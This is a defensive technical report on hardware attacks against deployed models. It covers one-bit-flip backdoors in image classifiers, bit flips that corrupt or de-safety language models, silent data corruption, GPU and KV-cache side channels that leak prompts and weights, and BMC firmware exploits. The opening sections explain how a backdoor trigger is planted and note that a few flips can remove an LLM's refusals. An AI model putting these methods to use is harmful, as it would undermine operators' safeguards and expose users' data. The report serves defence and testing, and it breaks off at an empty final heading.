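A model that suddenly gets everything wrong will probably be noticed within minutes. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted backdoors in image-recognition models by flipping one bit in each. On average, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6 per cent of pictures with the trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

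The OneFlip attack flips a bit that changes a weight only moderately, since flipping the top exponent bit could wreck the model and reveal the attack. Suppose the flip raises one weight in the last layer from 0.75 to 1.5. The neuron that feeds this weight normally outputs about 0.1, so its contribution to one category's score rises only from about 0.075 to 0.15. The trigger is a faint pattern that makes the neuron output 10. The contribution is then 15, which is enough to outweigh the other categories' scores.

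The flip has almost no effect on pictures without the trigger. In a test with ten categories, the altered models classified 10.24 per cent of these pictures as the attacker's category, about what chance would give. With 1,000 categories, the figure was 0.11 per cent.

Suppose the shop used a vision model to check customers' photographs of broken goods. A backdoor could make the model accept any photograph containing the trigger, without changing its results in tests on ordinary photographs. The attacker would need a copy of the model's weights, code running on the same machine and a way to submit a photograph. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low because many companies keep their models secret and getting onto the right machine is difficult. But these obstacles offer little protection if the shop uses a public model on a shared server.

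A better reason for doubt is that memory rarely flips only the bit an attacker wants. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that one unintended flip in the exponent of a 32-bit weight can wreck the model, and that published success rates typically come from one favourable result on one device. OneFlip's real flips were in the main memory of two desktop computers, so they are not evidence that the attack works on a GPU. But ROBBIN itself aims to design backdoors around the flips that a particular chip allows, so imprecise flips may not remain an obstacle.

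Integer formats are not a reliable defence against backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes SOLEFLIP, another one-bit backdoor, which works on quantized models. A backdoor needs only a moderate change to a well-chosen weight, and flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer can produce a change that large.

Retraining a model gives only partial protection. After Li and colleagues trained their models a little further, the attack's average success rate fell to between about 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model, but the best combinations of bit and trigger still worked about 99 per cent of the time. An attacker without the new weights would have to find those combinations by trial and error, which gives the operator more chances to notice the attack.

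### Single-bit faults in language-model files

People who run language models on their own machines often download them as a single .gguf file, a common format for quantized models. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for individual bits in such files that would do unusual damage if flipped. They tested versions of the Chinese model families Qwen and DeepSeek and report that one flip could reduce accuracy from 73.5 per cent to zero.

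The kind of failure depended on where the flip occurred. Flips in the file's header or descriptive data reduced accuracy to zero, while models with flipped bits in their weights still answered, but badly. When the team flipped bits it had selected for causing factual errors, 85.6 per cent of the sampled answers contained factual or logical mistakes. Smaller models were more fragile than larger ones. Models that still answer are the greater worry for an operator, because nothing crashes and the text may read well.

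These results support the view that a few bits matter far more than the rest, but the exact figures should be treated with caution. When the team flipped random bits for comparison, one measure of accuracy averaged 57.3 per cent. If that figure is comparable with the 73.5 per cent, the loss is surprisingly large for one random bit among billions. The paper also describes each group as undergoing "500-bit flip units", so the comparison may not represent one accidental flip.

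The paper calls the attack remote, but the attacker first gains access to the machine and runs a program there. This makes them at least a co-tenant on a system map, not a customer who can only send text. The reported attack rate of 464.3 times a second is also too low for an ordinary Rowhammer attack, unless it measures something other than row activations. At that rate, a program would activate a row about 30 times in a 64-millisecond refresh period, while DDR4 memory needs about 10,000 activations to flip a bit.

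*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) showed on a GPU with GDDR6 memory that a few bit flips can also remove a language model's refusals.

### How often hardware fails by accident

Accidental errors that the hardware detects are the easiest to count. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours of records from Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. An H100 there ran for an average of 88,768 hours (about ten years) between uncorrectable memory errors, and an A100 for 283,271 hours (about 32 years). Most of the difference is explained by memory size, since each H100 had 96 gigabytes and each A100 had 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's interval was only about a quarter shorter.

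At the H100 rate, a service with eight GPUs would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 15 months, and one with 1,000 GPUs about every four days. The rate is based on only 24 errors in 146 days, so the true average time between errors on one GPU could plausibly be anywhere from 60,000 to 140,000 hours. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) has much more data, covering 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers over 67.77 million device-hours.

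These errors mostly reduce availability. In one case on Delta, an H100 server was out of service for 19 hours. Memory was also a minor cause of errors on the A100s. Of 14,821 critical errors, 34 were uncorrectable memory errors and 3,857 came from the small processor built into the GPU to manage it. The H100s had only three errors from that processor.

Silent data corruption is harder to count. Meta (2025) estimates about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of random bit flips. The one-per-thousand figure is best read as the share of devices with a defect, rather than a yearly rate. On that reading, there is about a 0.8 per cent chance that a service with eight GPUs has at least one defective GPU.

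*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini, and six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3. Meta used 16,000 H100s, so its rate was about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 40 times lower than the rate of detected memory errors on Delta's H100s. Like the share of Llama 3 interruptions, this rate is only a lower bound.

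### What silent errors do during training

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn for producing silent errors. They trained the same models on each of these and on a healthy server, using software that made healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

Error rates differed enormously between servers. On the worst, about 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. On several others, fewer than one in 100 million were wrong, and three servers showed no errors in that test. Errors also came in bursts. In a longer run, one server worked perfectly for 450 training steps before its model began to drift from the healthy one.

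Engineers usually watch the training loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. In the runs that trained a model from scratch, the loss looked the same on every faulty server as on the healthy one, even as the weights drifted apart. This drift was not necessarily harmful. When the team gave an existing model further training on specific tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training examples had come in a different order.

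The exception was one server where the loss jumped near the end of training on a set of reading questions. The finished model scored zero, compared with 90.8 per cent on the healthy server. The same server produced normal models for mathematics and science questions, so a team that tested it on only one of those tasks would have passed it. Two other servers also had jumps on the reading task, but theirs came earlier and training recovered.

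An error's immediate effect on training can be a poor guide to its lasting effect. Xia and colleagues injected errors into small language models during training and compared the greatest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Errors in the numbers that determine how much each word draws on earlier words barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Errors elsewhere often caused large jumps that later training repaired. The team corrupted 100,000 values at a time, in 1 per cent of training steps, so the results show which parts of a model are sensitive, but not how much damage to expect in practice. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) measures how the effect varies with the bit position, the type of GPU calculation and the stage of execution, and finds that a fault in one place can disrupt the whole training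 process.

### Matching the check to the damage

Each of the four common checks misses something:

| Damage | Weight checksum | Range limit | Repeat on another machine | Known test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip in a weight's top exponent bit | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the answer changes | Catch it if accuracy falls sharply |
| One-bit backdoor | Catches it | Catches it only if the limit is tight | Catches it if the input contains the trigger | Usually miss it if they compare only final answers |
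| Altered library code | Misses it | May miss it | Catches it if the other copy is intact | Catch it if many answers change |
| Defective arithmetic circuit | Misses it | Usually misses it | Usually catches it | Catch it only if the fault occurs during the test |

A weight checksum is a short value that software computes from all of a model's weights. The operator records it when the model is known to be good, then recomputes it later and compares the two values. With a cryptographic hash, a single flipped bit anywhere changes the result. The check has to cover the copy in GPU memory, because the file on disk will still be correct after a flip in memory. The recorded value should be kept on another machine, out of reach of anyone who takes over the GPU.

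Li and colleagues object that attackers can flip a bit between checks, and that frequent checks use up processing time and memory bandwidth. But reading the weights takes little time, at least on a recent GPU. A Rubin GPU needs about 7 milliseconds to read Llama 3.1 70B, so doing it once a minute would take about 0.01 per cent of its time. Computing a cryptographic hash would add to that. The interval between checks limits how long a flip can go unnoticed.

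A checksum shows only that the weights have not changed since it was recorded. If a faulty server corrupted them during training, the checksum was computed from the corrupted weights, so later checks will still pass.

A checksum of the weights also doesn't cover the code that uses them. In the formula fₕ(x; w′), it tests whether w′, the weights in memory, still equals w. The libraries that do the arithmetic are part of h, so a checksum would have passed even after the GPUBreach team altered NVIDIA's matrix library. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Frameflip, a similar attack on library code, and reports that it evades all known defences, generally because those defences check the model and not the code that runs it. Operators can extend the checksum to library code in memory, but few tools for protecting models do so.

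**Range limits.** Software can reject any weight or intermediate result outside the range seen in normal use. This catches a weight of 1,024 in a layer where none should exceed 1. The published OneFlip attack makes the altered weight larger than those around it, so a tight limit for each layer would probably catch that too. A limit on the stored values of 8-bit integers is much less useful, because a corrupted value such as −125 is also an ordinary one.

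Range limits often miss errors caused by defective circuits. Of the 600 million corrupted values that Tung and colleagues examined from their simulated GPU, only 1.01 per cent were infinities or "not a number", the special values that software most often checks for. About half were zeros, which pass almost any range check. Most of the rest were ordinary numbers with several bits wrong, and the exponent bits were the least affected. A defence tested only against single random flips may therefore perform much worse on real hardware faults.

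**Redundancy.** Running a calculation twice and comparing the results detects an error but doubles the computation. Running it three times and taking the majority result also corrects the error, but triples the computation. Runs on the same GPU share any flipped weight, altered library or permanent defect, so they may agree on the same wrong answer. Different machines rarely share a fault, but the comparison then has to allow for small differences in rounding. The shop could limit these repeat runs to refunds above, say, £200, where an error costs the most.

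Selective repetition takes much less computation than full repetition. In training, Xia and colleagues recompute only the calculations whose errors are hard to detect later, and use simpler checks elsewhere. This added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. The method relies on errors being brief and not recurring in the same way, so it may miss a permanent defect. Ma and colleagues tried a lighter check, adding checksums to the matrix multiplications, and found it unreliable on their faulty servers. They suggest a spare machine that repeats the work of a different server at each step. With 100 servers, this adds about 1 per cent to the computation but checks each server only once in 100 steps, so it can miss short bursts of errors.

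**Test inputs with known correct answers** are the best check against altered library code, because they test the weights, code and hardware together. If a fraction q of answers is wrong, n independent tests all miss the problem with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After an attack like GPUHammer's, nearly every answer is wrong, so a few tests are enough. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, 300 tests all miss the problem about 5 per cent of the time.

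This calculation doesn't work for a backdoor, because the operator doesn't know the trigger and so can't include it in the tests. If OneFlip changes 0.06 per cent of ordinary answers, 300 tests will miss it about 84 per cent of the time. The operator can do better by recording the model's raw scores as well as its final answers. In the earlier example, the altered weight raises a contribution from 0.075 to 0.15 even without the trigger. That change is too small to alter the answer but far larger than rounding would cause.

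Tests can also miss an intermittent defect if they run when the machine is lightly loaded. Ma and colleagues found that one server produced errors far less often when their monitoring slowed it down. Some of their servers passed the cloud company's tests at first and failed only after a period of use. Operators should therefore repeat the tests throughout a machine's life and run them while it is busy.

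A failed check also casts doubt on the answers given since the last passed check. If the shop checks its model's weights every ten minutes, up to ten minutes of refunds may be wrong. The shop should be able to list those refunds, and it could hold large refunds until the next check passes.

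## Finding what the hardware leaks about models and their users

Someone can learn about a model or its users just by watching the hardware. A flipped bit changes what the model computes, so an operator has some chance of noticing it. Watching is harder to notice because the weights still match their checksum and every test input still gets the right answer.

An observer might want to learn the model's architecture (the type, size and order of its layers), its weights, users' prompts and replies, or whether a particular record was in the training data (membership). Published attacks differ greatly in how much of this they recover. They also differ in the access they need: code running on the same GPU, code on a linked GPU, an ordinary account on the service, or a probe near the chip. The system map shows who has each kind of access, so an analyst can use it to decide which leaks to test for.

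### Data left behind in GPU memory

The simplest leak is of data left in memory. A GPU's processors work in clusters, and each cluster has a small, fast memory for numbers that a program needs repeatedly. On some GPUs, this memory isn't erased when one program finishes and another starts, so the second program can get the first program's data by reading the memory before writing to it.

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) used this to follow another user's conversation with a language model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The attacker needed only permission to run GPU programs, and the leak also crossed container boundaries. The attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes after each of the model's 33 layers, or 181 megabytes per query.

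About 80 megabytes of that were weights, which is less than 2 per cent of a model with 7 billion weights and far too little to copy it. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed it would be enough to identify which public model the victim was using, so that the attacker could download the same one. The attacker then looked for the input to the last layer, a list of numbers that, at only 4 kilobytes, fits entirely in the fast memory. Multiplying this list by the last layer's public weights gives the next token of the reply. The recovered text was nearly complete, though some words were missing, repeated or replaced by similar ones.

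This attack would not work the same way against a private model, because the attacker would not have the last layer's weights. The two researchers also replaced one routine in the victim's software, llama.cpp, with their own more conventional version, because the original didn't keep the whole list in fast memory. The leak is certain, but the amount of text an attacker gets depends on the victim's software.

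Sorensen and Khlaaf found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it on some Imagination GPUs. By February 2024, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, but AMD's devices were still vulnerable. An Apple M2 laptop still leaked in January. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected, and two tests on Intel GPUs did not find the leak.

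A fix can also be incomplete. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs cleared the memory with a separate GPU program, so an attacker's program could run between the computation and the clearing. An analyst should therefore check whether the clearing happens in the same step as the computation.

To test for leaks, an analyst can run one program that fills the fast memory with a known value and another, in a different container or virtual machine, that looks for that value. Sorensen and Khlaaf published code for this. The second program should look for the exact value, since some Arm devices returned other non-zero numbers that Arm said were not a leak. The analyst should use the same sharing mode as the live service and repeat the test after each driver update.

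### Partitions that still share some parts

Clearing memory does not help if tenants run at the same time and compete for the same parts. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is supposed to prevent this competition by dividing the chip itself. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identifies two things that MIG leaves shared on NVIDIA's GH200, a data-centre module that joins a CPU to a Hopper GPU.

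The GPU in a GH200 can read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often it reads each region, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data into GPU memory. All MIG partitions share one pool of counters, and containers in different partitions use the same driver. A spy can repeatedly trigger moves of its own data and time them. These moves take longer when the driver is busy with another tenant's work.

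The team recorded these delays for about 48 seconds at a time while a neighbouring partition ran one of 20 language models. A classifier trained on such recordings identified the model with up to 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. When the team trained it on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. For one small model, Gemma 3 1B, the team could also use the delays to estimate how many tokens the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The spy could also identify programs that used only the CPU, with up to 89 per cent accuracy among 25 candidates.

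None of this recovers model weights or text. NVIDIA told the team that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The team replied that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA has a point about coarseness, since a neighbour who learns that the shop runs a public Llama model has learned little. The leak matters more if the choice of model is secret, or if an attacker needs to know the model before trying another attack.

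The experiments were also easier than spying on a live service. The test between providers relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, but a live service may load its model once and run it for weeks. The token estimate assumed one request at a time, whereas most services process requests in batches. The classifier only had to choose among 20 models it had been trained to recognise.

Still, an analyst can't treat a MIG partition as free of leaks. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite other work that found leaks through a shared address-lookup cache and through memory-barrier operations. They also cite an attack called MIGraine, which found leaks between partitions set up as separate virtual GPUs. Operators can't fix the shared counters themselves, because NVIDIA would have to give each partition its own. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it doesn't support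 Arm machines such as the GH200.

To check whether a partition leaks, a tester can run a random sequence of known jobs in it while a program in another partition records its own memory delays. The tester then trains a simple classifier to identify the jobs from one day's recordings and tests it on another day's. If the classifier clearly beats chance, the partition leaks at least the type of job. The tester then runs the same comparison with the model already loaded and serving batches, because that is what a real neighbour would see.

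### Links between GPUs

A tenant with a whole GPU may still be connected to another tenant's GPU. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) studied NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs joined by NVLink. A program on one GPU can use memory on another, and the researchers found that the GPU that owns the memory also caches the data. A spy can therefore place data in a neighbour's cache without running anything on the neighbour's GPU. If that data is slow to read later, the neighbour's work has pushed it out of the cache.

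The pattern of these delays over time identified which of six NVIDIA sample programs was running in all but about six of 7,200 recordings. The team also monitored the training of a very small neural network with one hidden layer. Average cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in that layer to 10,197 with 512, so the spy could tell four layer sizes apart. The team calls this part preliminary. The attack recovered only the size of the hidden layer, not weights or inputs, and it ran on a machine where no other programs disturbed the cache.

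Later attacks measure congestion on the link instead of the cache. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) infers what other users are running from how fast data moves over NVLink. *NVBleed* (2025) found that the leak crosses between two virtual machines on the same server, so one could identify which 3D character the other was rendering. Nazaraliyev and colleagues doubt that this approach will keep working, since it depends on filling the link, and the GH200's link between CPU and GPU carries 900 gigabytes per second.

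MIG divides the cache on newer GPUs, but it isn't available on machines of the DGX-1's generation, so those remain exposed. An operator can remove the problem by renting a whole group of linked GPUs to one customer, but a customer who needs only two GPUs may then leave six idle.

The first test checks whether a program in one tenant's environment can open memory on another tenant's GPU. On a correctly configured server, the program should get an error. The second test runs a steady transfer over NVLink while the other tenant's job starts and stops at random times, and checks whether the transfer rate changes when the job does.

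### Prompts that a stranger can guess from the delay

To exploit the leaks described so far, an attacker must run code on the server. The shop's customers can only send text, but that may be enough to learn what other customers wrote.

An inference engine stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the engine can reuse the stored results and answer sooner. An attacker can guess how another user's message begins, send that text, and time the reply. A quick reply suggests that someone recently sent the same opening, and the attacker can then extend the guess.

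*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the problem to engines looking up stored results by text alone, regardless of who sent it. The leak is easiest to exploit when the text is predictable. If customers fill in a standard refund form, a stranger could test whether a particular person has complained about a particular product. Guessing a free-form letter word by word is much harder. It is harder still with vLLM, a widely used engine that stores results in blocks of several tokens, because a guess has to match a whole block before the delay changes.

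In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured how well the timing signal survives on a live server with real users. The server ran vLLM with a model of 8 billion weights on an NVIDIA GB10. Each trial timed one prompt that was in the cache and one that was not. The cached prompt was faster in 79 per cent of pairs when the experiment added no traffic and in 63 per cent when two extra programs kept sending requests, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

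An attacker can compensate by comparing more pairs and going with the majority. To be right about 95 per cent of the time, the number of pairs has to be roughly

n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the share of pairs in which the cached prompt is faster. In a later and larger set of runs, p was 0.695 without added traffic, which gives about 15 pairs. It fell to 0.525 when the extra requests overlapped with about 61 per cent of the test, which gives about 1,080 pairs. Under constant extra traffic, however, p recovered to 0.584, and about 90 pairs would do. More load therefore doesn't always mean more protection, and an attacker can simply wait for a quiet hour. Abu Bakar argues that operators should never count traffic as a defence.

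Repeating a guess is harder than this formula suggests, because the engine also caches each guess. The attacker has to wait until the engine discards it before trying the same text again. A busy server also discards other users' text sooner. According to Abu Bakar, the early attack PromptPeek recovered shorter stretches of text with more than about 200 simultaneous users.

Published success rates vary, even for the same attack. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that three early attacks, including one called InputSnatch, reconstructed prompts 100 per cent of the time. Abu Bakar gives lower figures for InputSnatch: 62 per cent exact recovery in a medical setting and 43 to 100 per cent across types of legal question. The lower figures are the better basis for a risk estimate, though they too come from tests where the attacker knew what sort of text to expect. *Mirage* (2026) cites an audit that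 found the leak in commercial services, where timing measured from outside revealed when a service reused stored text.

To check whether two accounts share a cache, a tester sends a long random text from the first account. The tester then sends the same text and a new random text of equal length from the second account, in random order. Each pair needs new texts, because the second account's own requests also fill the cache. If the accounts don't share a cache, the repeated text has only about a one in forty chance of getting the faster response in more than 55 per cent of 400 pairs. The tester runs the test at quiet and busy times and reports how many pairs an attacker would need. An operator can also read the engine's counters, which show directly whether one account's request reused another's text.

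### Delays from a processor that saves power

Response times can also leak information about the training data. Some models run partly or wholly on CPUs, and recent Intel processors include a unit called AMX that speeds up matrix arithmetic. To save power, the processor switches the unit off when it's idle and back on when a program needs it.

*GATEBLEED* (2025) found that the time a single AMX instruction takes depends on how long ago the AMX unit was last used. The difference was up to 20,000 clock cycles, or about 7 microseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor. If a model's use of the unit depends on its input, the delay reveals something about that input. Some models stop early when they are confident, and models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the delay can hint at whether an input was in the training data.

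The attack used such delays to determine whether a record was in the training data, with high accuracy according to the paper. It did not recover the record's contents, but membership alone can reveal a patient's diagnosis if the model was trained on a cancer hospital's data. The attack can also infer which "expert" handled an input in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different inputs to different parts of its network.

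The membership attack in *GATEBLEED* needs neither the model's confidence scores nor its answer, so hiding the scores, as services often do, doesn't stop it. *GATEBLEED* also found more than a dozen exploitable pieces of code in common machine learning software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, so the weakness isn't limited to unusual programs.

A delay of 7 microseconds is easy to measure from the same machine but small compared with the usual variation in internet delays. A remote attacker would probably need many measurements of the same record, and other users' requests might keep the AMX unit powered on. The measured delays come from AMX, so a service that does all its matrix arithmetic on GPUs avoids this leak. *GATEBLEED* warns that other accelerators with similar power management may have the same problem.

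One test is to time the model on a few hundred records from its training data and on comparable records that were not in that data, leaving the same idle period before each. If the two sets of times differ, the tester can repeat the test over the network to find out whether an outsider could detect the difference.

### Radio signals from the chip

A chip's electric currents change as it calculates, and changing currents give off weak radio waves. An attacker can record these waves with a probe close to the chip and compare them with what different calculations should produce. The recordings can reveal a model's architecture, its weights or the text it processes, but each requires a separate attack.

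*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete result for architecture. The researchers attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running models in devices such as cameras. They removed the fan and heat sink, recorded the signal from a complete run of the unknown model, then worked out its settings one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran the possible versions on the same device and chose the one whose signal matched best. Trying all 5,530 possible settings for a layer takes about three hours.

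Across 18 real models, they recovered 99.91 per cent of the settings on average. A typical mistake was to report 963 neurons in a layer that had 965. Each layer takes three hours, so the smallest model, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, about a month. The method assumes that the attacker can load his own models onto the device. For models where layers branch and rejoin, the team also assumed that he guesses the connections correctly. The method doesn't recover weights, so the attacker would still have to train the copied design.

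Weights are much harder to get. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, attacked two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards. A GPU adds up a neuron's inputs step by step:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

where sⱼ is the running total after step j, wⱼ is a weight and xⱼ is an input. If the attacker knows the input and the previous total, he can try every likely value of wⱼ, predict how many bits would change in each case, and see which prediction best fits the recordings. For a 16-bit weight, that means about 35,000 candidates. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

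On the older board, recording took 10 days and required up to 20 million measurements. After another day or two of preparation, each weight took about six minutes to recover. The team recovered 9,564 of the millions of parameters in an image-recognition model, all from its first two layers. At that rate, five million weights would take one computer 57 years, though many computers could share the work. On the newer board, the team recovered only 316 parameters, all from the first layer, because the chip combines four weights at a time in later layers and an attacker would have to guess all four together. By contrast, an attacker who gets into GPU memory by corrupting page tables can copy whole models.

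The methods are improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered a two-layer network's weights from Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic for large models. They also detected signals related to individual weights from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, with the antenna a metre away behind glass. That took 2 million recordings, and they assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in each calculation. They say exploiting this isn't yet practical. However, a company that adapts a public model often changes only a small set of weights, and an attacker would then need only those.

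Text can leak too. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 that was running the same Llama model. They collected about 2,400 recordings for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". Their classifier then recognised these words in new recordings 97.2 per cent of the time.

For words outside the training set, the best method never placed the right word among its top five guesses, although the right word was in the top 100 of about 128,000 in 67 per cent of cases. The guesses still tended to be related words, so an observer might learn, for example, that the user was asking about a medical topic. The team also reports recovering the key word of a prompt in 88.7 per cent of cases, but every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word, which is a much easier test than recovering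 ordinary text. The experiment also fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal to mark the start of each calculation, neither of which an attacker could count on.

Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from an Edge TPU in *Leaking at the Edge*. They point out that attackers can reach small devices far more easily than machines in a data centre. Data centres are also noisier, because many GPUs emit radio signals at once inside metal racks and each processes several customers' requests together. An intruder close enough to pick up these signals could also tap the memory connections or steal a disk, which would probably be quicker. Radio leaks therefore matter mostly for models in cameras, cars, clinics and other places where a stranger can spend days with the device.

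To test for leakage, researchers record many runs with one fixed input and many with random inputs, in mixed order, then use a t-test to compare the two groups' average signals at each moment. They usually treat a t-value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of leakage. A recording with a million points will cross that threshold about seven times by chance, so a point should count only if it crosses again in a second set of recordings. A positive result shows that the signal depends on the data, but not that anyone could reconstruct the data from it.

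### What the defences cost

No single defence covers every kind of access:

| Defence | What it prevents | What still leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear memory between programs | Reading leftover data | Timing and radio signals | Some loss of speed |
| Partition the GPU | Most competition for cache and memory | Shared counters, drivers and links | Unused capacity |
| Give one customer all the linked GPUs | Spying from a neighbouring GPU | Response times and radio signals | More unused capacity |
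| Separate prompt caches | Guessing other users' prompts | Prompts of people who share an account | Repeated computation |
| Constant response times | Timing of replies | Anything measured on the machine itself | Slower replies for everyone |
| Metal shielding | Radio signals at a distance | Signals to a probe inside the case | Materials and cooling |

Clearing memory is the easiest to justify. NVIDIA and Intel GPUs already seem to do it, so the loss of speed is evidently tolerable.

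Separate prompt caches can make users wait longer for a response. Suppose the shop's instructions take up 2,000 tokens and a customer's first message 100. With a shared cache, the engine processes only the 100 new tokens, but with separate caches it processes all 2,100 for every new customer. Abu Bakar cites a test on a model with 235 billion weights in which full separation increased the wait for the first token by about 50 per cent. SafeKV, which separates only sensitive text, reduced the increase to about 12 per cent, but it stopped 94 per cent of attacks on average rather than all of them.

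The shop may not have to make that trade. Its instructions are the same for everyone, so customers can share the stored results for them as long as the instructions contain nothing secret. Everything from the customer's first word onwards can go into a separate cache. *Governing the KV Cache* describes a way to do this by adding a secret value for each user to the cache lookup after the shared part, so that an attacker's guess can't match another customer's text.

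Making every response take the same time removes most of what customers gain from caching. If a cached prompt takes 0.2 seconds and a new one takes one second, everyone has to wait one second. Delaying only the first token may not be enough, because *Mirage* assumes an attacker who times the whole stream of tokens. Adding a random delay slows responses less but is weaker, since an attacker can average it out over many requests. To address the power-saving leak, an operator could keep the matrix unit powered on all the time and pay for the extra electricity.

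Shielding should work well against an antenna across the room, as *Kraken* predicts, but not against someone who can open the case. Device makers can also shuffle the order of calculations or add dummy ones, so that recordings no longer line up. Both of these changes slow the device, and the researchers who suggest them for language models haven't measured by how much.

The shop should test its prompt cache first, because anyone who can write to its customer service can try to attack the cache. The test takes an afternoon, and separate caches remove the problem. If the shop also rents part of a GPU, it should run the leftover-memory test and ask who uses the other partitions. It can leave the risk from radio signals to the company that guards the building, unless it puts a model into a device that customers take home.

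## Checking firmware, management controllers and the supply chain

Someone who controls a server's firmware can read, change or switch off the model running on it, and most security tools would show nothing unusual. By comparison, a tenant who times a shared cache learns only a little about a neighbour's model. There is also evidence that criminals or spies have used firmware flaws in real attacks, but there is no such evidence yet for bit flips in GPU memory.

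### What runs before the operating system

A server starts in stages. The BMC runs whenever the server has mains power, even before the server is switched on. The start-up firmware (UEFI, which many people still call the BIOS) then prepares the processors and memory and loads the bootloader. The bootloader loads the operating system, which loads the GPU driver. Only then can an inference engine load the model's weights into memory.

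Each boot stage can alter what it loads next. For example, an attacker who controls the bootloader can load an altered operating system that hides their files from every listing. A security tool running inside that operating system relies on the same altered code, so a clean report is weak evidence that the machine is safe. Secure Boot reduces this danger by making the start-up firmware reject any bootloader without a valid signature, but anyone who can change the firmware settings may be able to turn it off.

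Reinstalling the operating system rewrites only the disk, so an attacker's code in the firmware survives. Firmware is also easy to leave out of an inventory, since many inventory tools list only what the operating system can detect. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains that a baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own firmware, operating system, network software and IP address. A company with 100 servers may therefore have 200 computers on its networks, and an inventory that lists only the servers omits the 100 BMCs that can control them.

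### What control of a BMC allows

A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff manage a server without going to the data centre. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, they can use the server's screen and keyboard remotely, change its start-up settings, install firmware, and read its temperature and power use. An intruder who logs in to the BMC can do the same. On the shop's model server, he could start the machine from his own disk image and copy any unencrypted data on its disk, perhaps including the weights and the payment credential.

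To test how hard it is to break into a baseboard management controller (BMC), NVIDIA's security researchers examined a firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies BMC firmware for servers across the industry. They didn't have the source code, but they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

One flaw revealed usernames through timing. The firmware compared a submitted username with the real one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch, so a guess with more correct letters at the start took slightly longer to fail. There are 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possible usernames of eight lower-case letters, but an attacker who can confirm one letter at a time needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, plus repeats to average out timing noise. With a valid username, an attacker could then exploit a weakness that researchers first identified in 2013. The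 baseboard management controller sends a hash, or scrambled version, of a user's password to anyone who supplies that user's name, and the attacker can test password guesses against the hash on their own computer.

Another flaw let the team run its own code without a username or password. Overlong input during a login attempt overwrote part of the BMC's memory. The firmware lacked protections that have been standard in ordinary operating systems for years, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses.

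The team then used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the server's start-up options and get a command line on the host without entering a password. Secure Boot was off on this machine. If it had been on, the team could have turned it off from the BMC, unless a password protected the start-up settings. The team also confirmed that the BMC could disable Secure Boot by writing directly to the chip that holds the host's start-up firmware.

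NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI so that AMI could patch them. Finding 18 flaws doesn't show that AMI's firmware is worse than its competitors', because the team examined only one package. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than 12 new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, so operators can't count on avoiding the problem by switching brands.

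### Evidence of real attacks

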